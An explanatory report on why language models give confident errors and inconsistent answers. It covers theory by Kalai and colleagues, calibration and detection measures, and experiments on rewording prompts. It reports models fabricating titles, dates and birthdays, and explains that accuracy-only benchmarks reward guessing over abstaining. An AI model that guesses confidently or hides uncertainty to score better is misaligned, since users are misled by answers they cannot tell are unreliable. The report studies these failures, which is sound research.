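# Confident errors and inconsistent answers in AI language models, and why they go unnoticed

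## What the failure is and where a warning could appear

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. They answer most everyday questions well, but they also state falsehoods as fluently as truths, a failure commonly called "hallucination". A model may also answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. In both cases, the program continues without reliably reporting that something went wrong.

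Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, is the paper's first author). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek's R1 answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the replies, as the paper prints them, expresses any doubt.

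A *confident error* is a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt. It is also a *fabrication* if it supplies specific invented content, such as a title, a date, a quotation or the result of a test that nobody ran. The three dissertation titles are fabrications, and newer chatbots still produce fabrications. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT proposed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT first said that the letters can stand for different things, but that caveat is about the ambiguity of abbreviations and doesn't indicate that the meaning it gave is made up.

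Conventional software tends to fail visibly, so people who build on it can plan for missing answers. If a library's database holds no dissertation under a given name, the query returns no row. If a program needs a number and receives a word, it usually halts with an error message. Kalai and colleagues point out that one could build a question-answering system that behaves similarly, using a fixed list of answers and a calculator and responding "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate anything, but it would be useless for nearly everything people want from a chatbot.

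A language model has no equivalent of an empty search result. It can write "I don't know", but those words are generated text like any other, and whether they appear depends on training. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with a prompt that expressly allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. Of roughly 11,400 replies, 66% were "NA" and about a third assigned the non-existent organism to a category. Error rates ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

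### How a model arrives at an answer

The *prompt* is everything the model receives: the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, attached documents and the conversation so far. Software splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives their usual length as three or four characters. The network converts the tokens into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. The numbers it computes along the way are called *activations*. It uses the final activations to calculate *token probabilities*, which express how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

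The program usually picks the next token partly by chance. A setting called *temperature* controls how much. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often.

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 0.85 and Sydney 0.10. If the program picks the next word at random in proportion to those probabilities, about one run in ten continues with Sydney. The rest of the answer then has to fit a sentence about Sydney, and it will probably read just as smoothly. No step failed in that run, since the program worked the same way as in the runs that produced Canberra.

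So a token probability measures how expected a piece of text is, given what comes before it, which is related to truth but a different thing. The gap grows over a whole answer, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of ten tokens at 0.9 each gives about 0.35, so a long answer scores low even when every token was likely. The score also drops when the same answer can be phrased in several ways. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model can spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each version then looks doubtful on its own, even though all three name the same city.

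Training does not tie these numbers to truth either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that announced the 2025 preprint, explains that the text used in pretraining, the first stage, has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns to approximate examples of fluent language. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. The preprint turns this observation into a theorem that holds under certain conditions. Later training pushes the model toward helpful answers without adding a step that looks facts up. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, similarly notes that predicting the next token can produce accurate or inaccurate text.

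Many assistants now search the web or run code before they answer. None of the chatbots in the dissertation test searched, and if they had, they would probably have only needed to copy a title from a web page. But tools change the errors more than they eliminate them. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) note in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* that a model can retrieve a source and misread it, or run incorrect code.

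### Four places to look for a warning

An *error signal* is anything that distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one when the model answers. It could appear in the answer's wording, the token probabilities, the activations, or a check outside the model.

The wording is the only one of these that every reader sees. It includes hedges such as "probably", *abstention* (declining to answer or replying "I don't know"), and *self-report* (a model's statements about its own answer, confidence or work, made when it is asked or trained to give them).

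A warning could also appear beneath the text, in the probabilities the model assigns to each token. A low probability at the decisive word, such as a surname or year, might mark a guess. Users of commercial chatbots often cannot see these probabilities, and sometimes researchers cannot either. They were not available for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, though they later became available.

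Reading the activations requires access to the network's internals while it runs. Researchers usually use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the answer is correct. A probe could in principle find a difference between right and wrong answers that doesn't appear in the text.

An *output audit* checks a system from outside the model by comparing its output with its other outputs or with independent records, without relying on the system's self-report. Examples are looking up Kalai's dissertation in a university catalogue and asking the system for the title five times to see whether the answers agree.

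A warning that a language model is wrong could appear in its wording, its token probabilities or its activations. People sometimes say that models have no internal error signal, but that could be true of one of these places and false of another. Sharpton and colleagues write that a model provides "no reliable signal" to tell accurate output from invention, because a fabricated citation is written with the same fluency and confidence as a real one. Their reason concerns the wording, where their readers would look, and leaves open what the probabilities or activations might contain. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort detection methods by where they read uncertainty and find that performance differs between these places.

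### One question in several wordings

*Equivalent prompts* are requests that differ in wording, format or order but have the same correct answer and contain no extra hints. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" and "Name the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature" are equivalent, and the answer to both is Jon Fosse. "Which Norwegian writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" has the same answer but is not equivalent, because "Norwegian" is an extra hint.

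Suppose a model answers "Haruki Murakami" to the first question and "Jon Fosse" to the second. Its first answer is a *wording-dependent error*, a wrong answer to a question the model gets right when it is put in some equivalent way. If the model gets the laureate wrong under every wording, the error is *persistent*. Nobody can try every wording, so calling an error persistent is always provisional. Kim and colleagues note that, in their own version of the test, another rewording may still produce the correct answer, but once a correct answer has appeared, further rewordings can't change that result.

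Because the program draws its tokens at random, its answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. A single right answer after a rewording may therefore be due to chance. An experiment on wording has to repeat each version several times or turn the randomness off.

Fabrication and inconsistency can look like separate problems, one about facts and the other about stability. For anyone trying to notice them they are much the same problem. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Any one of those looks like a perfectly ordinary birthday. Side by side, they show that at least two are wrong, even to a reader who has no idea when Kalai was born. (The true date is in autumn, so all three are.)

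Comparison has limits too, because repeated answers can agree and still be false. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the word has only one. Since the model gave only two different answers, someone who asked twice could easily have got the same one both times and taken the match for confirmation. A reader can check the count by spelling out the word, and can check a birthday against an outside record.

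### Two ways to score a warning

Most of the evidence on error signals comes as one of two measurements, and they answer different questions.

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. The confidence may be a number the model states in its text or one that researchers compute from the token probabilities, and these two numbers can differ. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the confidence is the probability the model assigns to A, B, C or D. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning,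 a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

Good calibration does not by itself reveal which answers are wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

Researchers measure how well a score detects errors using *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In error detection, the positive cases are the wrong answers. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a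 perfect ranking gives 1.

A model's confidence scores can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated. A model that reports 99% confidence on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but a reader who sees "98%" has little reason to check. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a cut-off flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so about five in six flags are false alarms. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how much effort each check takes and how much harm a missed error does, which AUROC doesn't measure.

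### The dispute over names

"Hallucination" has no agreed meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's entry into this field to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document does not support, including true statements. In later work on chatbots, it mostly means a false statement. Suppose a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues note that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on factual questions might call it correct.

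Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, Kim and colleagues found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as unfaithfulness to a source and 4% as inconsistency within a response. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work made this distinction. Definitions can differ even between sources connected to the same person. The 2025 preprint uses the phrase "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", while *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, defines a hallucination as any false information a model outputs.

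"Confabulation", which some researchers prefer, is worse. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for errors that are arbitrary, in the sense that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the cancer drug sotorasib: asked for its target, a model sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues use the same word for errors that survive every rewording, and call those that some rewording cures "semantic illusions". Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. The two definitions overlap without matching:

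| Behaviour | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right on some attempts, wrong on others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Wrong on every attempt, with changing answers | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Wrong on every attempt, always with the same answer | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Both uses of "confabulation" are current. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, uses the older sense, and NIST applies the word even more broadly, to any false content that a system presents with confidence. A reader who sees a detection rate "for confabulations" has to check which meaning the researchers used.

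To avoid the dispute over terminology, the rest of this report uses the plain terms "confident error", "fabrication", "wording-dependent error" and "persistent error" as defined above. NIST records a complaint that "fabrication" also attributes human characteristics to a machine, and in ordinary English the word does suggest deliberate deception. Here it describes the content of an answer and implies nothing about intent.

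## What theory says about confident guessing

A model can produce confident errors even when its training has gone as planned. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons in their 2025 preprint. First, pretraining pushes a model to match the statistics of its training text, and they prove that a model that does this well will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. Second, after pretraining, developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses can outscore one that gives that answer.

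### Producing statements and judging them

The proof about pretraining links producing statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues turn the judging task into a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are plausible but false statements, picked at random with equal probability. Judging by coin toss would get half the items wrong on average.

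Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Write V for the set of valid statements, E for the set of plausible false ones, and |V| and |E| for the number in each. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model produces a false statement when it generates text. The misclassification rate is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong replies than valid ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. The term δ is the size of the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements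 it accepts and the total probability that the training text gives to those same statements.

The proof handles accepted and rejected statements separately. An accepted statement is misclassified if it is false. False statements share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates each accepted statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Accepted statements therefore add at least twice as much to the model's rate of generating errors as to its misclassification rate.

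The mistakes among the rejected statements are the valid ones. Twice their weight in the test equals the total probability that the training text gives to rejected statements, and the model's own total for those statements differs from this by at most δ. At most |V| of the rejected statements are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements receive very little of the model's total, at most |V|/|E|. The rest goes to false statements. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

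The inequality can be very tight, as the example of a single unknown birthday shows. Suppose the model must give a date and assigns each one an equal probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. Since the true date is the only valid reply, the inequality guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 364/365.

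A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The inequality still holds, because the model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text seldom contains, so δ is close to 1. The argument therefore depends on pretraining keeping δ small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that it does. Pretraining minimises a loss that grows as the model assigns less probability to the text it is learning from. If a model assigned too much or too little total probability to the accepted statements, multiplying all of those probabilities by one constant and rescaling would lower the loss. The slope of the loss as that constant changes equals δ, so training that settles at a minimum leaves δ near zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

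Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but it means only that the model matches its training text at one cut-off. The model's stated confidence may still not match how often it is right. A small δ also requires no knowledge, since a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

### Facts that appear once

The inequality implies a high error rate only where it is hard to judge whether an answer is correct, as it is for birthdays but not for spelling. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the right answer to each question is set at random, so no answer gives a clue to any other. If a question never came up in training, the model would be the same whatever the right answer was, so no method of judging can do better than a coin toss. The misclassification rate on such questions is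 therefore one half, and doubling it gives an error rate close to one, apart from the share of cases in which the model abstains, which it does as often as its training text does.

Turning this into a figure requires an estimate of how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a method for such estimates, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind roughly equals the fraction of past observations whose kind appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

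Kalai and colleagues call the corresponding fraction of the training examples the *singleton rate*, leaving out examples that answer "I don't know". For N training examples they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. In their illustration, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, and a pretrained model should then get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

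The errors fall on birthdays missing from the training data, not on those that appear once. The singletons are used only to estimate how many are missing. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses evenly among the dates for the rest, and its error rate is about the singleton rate. The "20%" also assumes a great deal of data. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.12, so the guarantee falls to roughly 8% even if δ is zero. With a hundred million, the guarantee is about 18%.

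The bound extends an earlier result by two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That result did not account for prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". The new bound includes both, and it holds however often the answer in the training text is "I don't know". Filling the training text with honest abstentions therefore would not solve the problem, though the singleton rate shrinks if fewer questions get an answer. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship between errors, singletons and calibration.

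The bound is uninformative for facts that appear often in the training data, because their singleton rate is zero. Country capitals are an example, and models seldom get them wrong. Invented references are harder to explain. Publications tend to appear repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 article and suggest that the cause could be a poor model, meaning one that is badly suited to storing such facts or has not learned them well.

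Their inequality also covers poor models, such as a trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the two before it. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", its prediction depends only on "out of" in both cases. It must therefore get at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it was trained on. The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" are a similar, more recent case. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. For references, though, this explanation is only a suggestion, and the 2026 article gives no measurement to support it. The part of the theory with the most precise numbers therefore doesn't firmly explain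 one of the most familiar kinds of fabrication.

### Whether errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, despite the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their bounds apply to pretrained models, before the later training that turns them into assistants. A system that answers from a fixed list and otherwise abstains never makes an error, and by their inequality it must have a large δ. The 2026 article concludes that a well-trained assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should no longer reproduce the guesses that a faithful imitation of its training text would contain.

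Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent falsehoods. They return to the 2023 framework and isolate a simpler property, innovation, which is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if its training data leaves enough out, and a model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods. Conversely, a model that produces falsehoods must be innovating, because the framework assumes that the training data is true, so any false statement must be new. A badly calibrated model that still innovates is therefore also likely to produce falsehoods.

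Under its basic assumptions, the 2023 bound contains a correction that grows with the size of the training set until the bound no longer guarantees any errors. This left open the possibility that training on enough text would eliminate them. Das and Srivastava's bounds depend on how much the model innovates and have no such correction, so more data alone does not help a model that keeps innovating.

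How much this proves depends on an assumption from the earlier paper that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but describes arithmetic poorly, because a model can follow a rule to get a sum right even if no document contains it. The framework also defines truth only by what the source of the training text might have contained, and it doesn't include prompts. The result is therefore best read as a theorem about arbitrary facts, which refines the argument of Kalai and colleagues more than it contradicts it. A model avoids such errors by adding nothing new where it has no pattern to go on, for example by answering "I don't know".

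A model that declines to answer in order to avoid invalid output can fail to cover the full range of valid output. Kalai and colleagues cite work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or leaves out many valid ones.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

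Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a guessed date still has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

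A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1−t), where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is q, a guess earns on average

q − (1−q) × t/(1−t)

Multiplying by (1−t) turns this into q − t, so guessing pays only when q exceeds t. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip; the 2026 article has 3.)

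In OpenAI's post about their preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. By accuracy, the usual measure, o4-mini is the better model, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions if errors lost points.

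| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

Any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for a wrong answer would reverse the ranking. But even the more cautious model is not cautious enough. It answered 48 questions in 100 and got more than half of those wrong, so with a penalty of one point or more, it would score lower than a program that always said "I don't know".

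Those scores are a little unfair, since nobody had told the models about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question states how errors count. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA this way on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero, because they kept answering questions on which their chance of being right was too low.

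The same experiment shows why a developer might not use a remedy. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, which makes the remedy look harmful. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer on the same ordinary questions, the remedy raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

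Guessing maximises the usual score, and that way of scoring is widespread. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

It is harder to show that these tests cause models to guess. OpenAI's post says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed explanation is that developers indirectly select for guessing when they choose data, methods and finished models by their scores. That is plausible, but the 2026 experiments vary the instructions given to finished models, not the scores used to guide development. A direct test would develop otherwise identical models under both kinds of scoring and compare how often they guess.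 Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of open rubrics, that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains well when given a threshold might still guess without one.

### When a detector can succeed

If a model does not hold back its errors, perhaps another program, a detector, could catch them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when that is possible in principle. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these is the real world, but the detector doesn't know which. It sees statements that are true in the real world one at a time, in any order, and every such statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement is true in a given world on the list, and whether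 the language model would produce it. After each statement it sees, the detector must declare whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, its declarations are always correct.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can do this only if another program could work out from the same examples which world is real. Learning theorists have studied that second problem since the 1960s, and it is impossible to solve for most collections of worlds.

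A toy case shows the difficulty. Suppose the true statements are either the whole numbers up to some limit or all the whole numbers, and suppose the model produces every whole number. Without a limit the model is faultless; with one, it produces falsehoods. A detector that has seen every number up to 1,000 cannot tell whether 1,000 is the limit. If it declares the model faultless, the real limit may be 1,000. If it declares the model faulty, 1,001 may turn up next. Whatever rule it follows, there is some world and some order of examples for which it never settles on the right verdict. (The paper's own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, is easier than its text claims. The smallest number to appear eventually gives the world away. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

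True examples can never rule out an account of the world that accepts some false statements as true, but labelled errors can. Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can always succeed if it receives every possible statement in turn, each marked true or false. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any of the statements marked false. If the model produces falsehoods at all, one of them will eventually appear on the list, and the detector will flag the model from then on.

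The method's simplicity limits the positive result. The detector never generalises from one error to another. It can flag a model only after an expert has labelled one of the model's falsehoods, which may take arbitrarily long, and the proof assumes that the labels are perfect. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Their detector also judges the model as a whole, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is true. For most models the overall judgement is known in advance, because a model that gives every string some probability must sometimes produce false ones, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out.

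Labels do not solve the problem of arbitrary facts either. The Is-It-Valid test of Kalai and colleagues includes labelled errors in its training data, and they prove that misclassification remains. This is compatible with the earlier result because their proof concerns a finite set of examples, while the earlier result assumes an endless supply. OpenAI's post compares the task to predicting pets' birthdays from photographs, which a program could not learn to do from any number of labelled examples.

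The impossibility theorem assumes a detector that sees which statements a model can produce, but not the token probabilities or activations behind them. It does not rule out that falsehoods leave traces there, which a detector could use in practice. A probe that researchers train on answers marked right or wrong also has the labelled errors that, in the theory, make detection possible.

### Abstaining at the right time

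Kalai and colleagues are right that a model can avoid confident errors by abstaining, but their rule for when to abstain depends on q, the chance that the answer is right. The mathematics does not guarantee that a model has a usable estimate of q, or that such an estimate would affect how the model words its reply.

OpenAI's post is optimistic on this point, noting that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Kalai and colleagues add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. That is true, but a model can be calibrated just by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which gives it no basis for answering one question and declining another.

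There is some evidence that models do better than this. For the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on GPT-5-mini. By default, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. When instructed to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question, 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly. If the answers it had already volunteered stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, against 43% of the volunteered ones. Something in the model distinguished questions it was likely to get wrong from those it had a fair chance of getting right, and its abstentions reflected this difference. But the distinction was weak, since most of the answers it volunteered were still wrong.

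The theory explains less about errors that depend on wording. In the arbitrary-facts analysis, each question's answer is chosen independently of the others, and each fact can be written in only one way. Two wordings of a question about the same birthday would count as two unrelated questions. So the bounds don't predict when a model that gives the right date under one wording will give a wrong one under another, or how often rewording the question would expose the error.

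## Experiments that put the same question in different words

Only experiments can show how often a change of wording turns a right answer into a wrong one. Early experiments mostly measured how such changes affected a model's score on a whole test. Sclar and colleagues (2023) reported that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and a bigger study by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found large differences in scores between paraphrased instructions. But a test score doesn't show whether a particular answer would have stayed the same if the question had been reworded, which is what someone asking a single question needs to know.

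### Steady scores, changing answers

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tracked individual questions across different versions of a prompt. They gave 16 openly available models eight multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. On Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the prompt opens with six worked examples, and they shuffled these into 50 orders. On Wiki-FACTOR, where the model has to pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, the prompt contains neither options nor examples, so they used a program to paraphrase it ten times. The researchers computed how probable each option was under the model, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than having it write out an answer.

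Ganesh and colleagues use two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in a test on which at least two of the prompts lead to different choices. *Self-consistency* is calculated for each question, as the probability that two prompts picked at random lead to the same choice. Suppose a model picks option A under seven of ten prompts and option B under the other three. Two random picks agree if both land on A (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both land on B (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so the self-consistency is 0.58. For a split of nine to one, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. They call a question consistent at 0.8 or above, so with ten prompts, a question still counts as consistent if one answer differs from the rest, but not if two do.

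On Med-HALT, Meta's Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across orderings. Its choice still changed on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but its choice changed on only 31% of them.

A model's average score can stay the same even when its answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions right. When the options are reordered, it gets eight of those wrong and eight others right. The score is still 35, though 16 answers have changed. Switching from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the score either, and a model that gets two thirds of a test wrong has many chances to make such switches.

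A right answer that depends on the wording deserves no more trust than a wrong one. If a model gets a question right under six orderings out of ten, a user who sees only one ordering cannot tell whether it is one of the six. Ganesh and colleagues therefore put both the right and the wrong answers to such a question in a single category, "randomness". On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, the models' accuracy was typically 25–30%, but they were consistently right on only 15–20% of questions.

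Other errors hardly change with the prompt. In one Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking the question again in another form would have exposed the first model's uncertainty but made the second look dependable. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent in this way, such as naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the civil rights movement (Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier). Inconsistent errors were far more common on Med-HALT, often where the answer was a number. Some guessing was unavoidable there because the set includes questions about images that the models never received.

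A question counts as ambiguous if even one wording changes the answer, so the ambiguity figure can only rise as researchers add wordings. Ganesh and colleagues used between 10 and 50, depending on the test. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out the same problem with repeated runs, and also report how often a random pair of runs disagrees. If a model departs from its usual answer one time in ten, five runs will show a change 41% of the time and ten runs 65% of the time, but a random pair will disagree 18% of the time regardless of the number of runs.

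### Detection scores and retrieval

If inconsistent answers are the ones the model is uncertain about, a score that measures uncertainty should find them. Ganesh and colleagues tried four uncertainty scores. Perplexity measures how unexpected the chosen answer is, and entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Surprisal compares the model's activations for the question alone with those for the question plus the answer. For SelfCheck, the researchers append "Is the above statement correct?" and measure the probability of "Yes".

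For each of the 16 models, the researchers averaged each score over the right answers and over the wrong ones, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across the models. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. Using four scores on the three main tests gave 12 comparisons of each kind. At the 5% significance level, the scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 comparisons, but right from wrong answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, all four scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers, but none separated right from wrong.

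Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that these techniques detect consistency rather than correctness is a little too strong, since half the comparisons did show a difference between right and wrong answers. The test also shows only that the average scores differ, not how well a score would rank individual answers, which would require a measure like AUROC. Still, the TruthfulQA result is what one would expect if a model gives a popular myth as readily as a fact, because a score built from the model's own probabilities would then do little to distinguish them.

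Ganesh and colleagues added *retrieval*, in which a program searches for relevant documents and puts them into the prompt. Their program searched Wikipedia by matching words. With retrieval, the models were consistently right on more questions. But among the remaining errors, more changed from consistent to inconsistent than the reverse, which the researchers attribute to the search fetching different documents for different paraphrases.

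The evidence for that explanation is good on Wiki-FACTOR. Across the 16 models, the documents changed with the wording for about 70–75% of the questions answered inconsistently, against 24–29% of those answered correctly every time. The evidence is weak on FEVER, a test of judging whether claims are true, because the documents changed for most questions of every kind.

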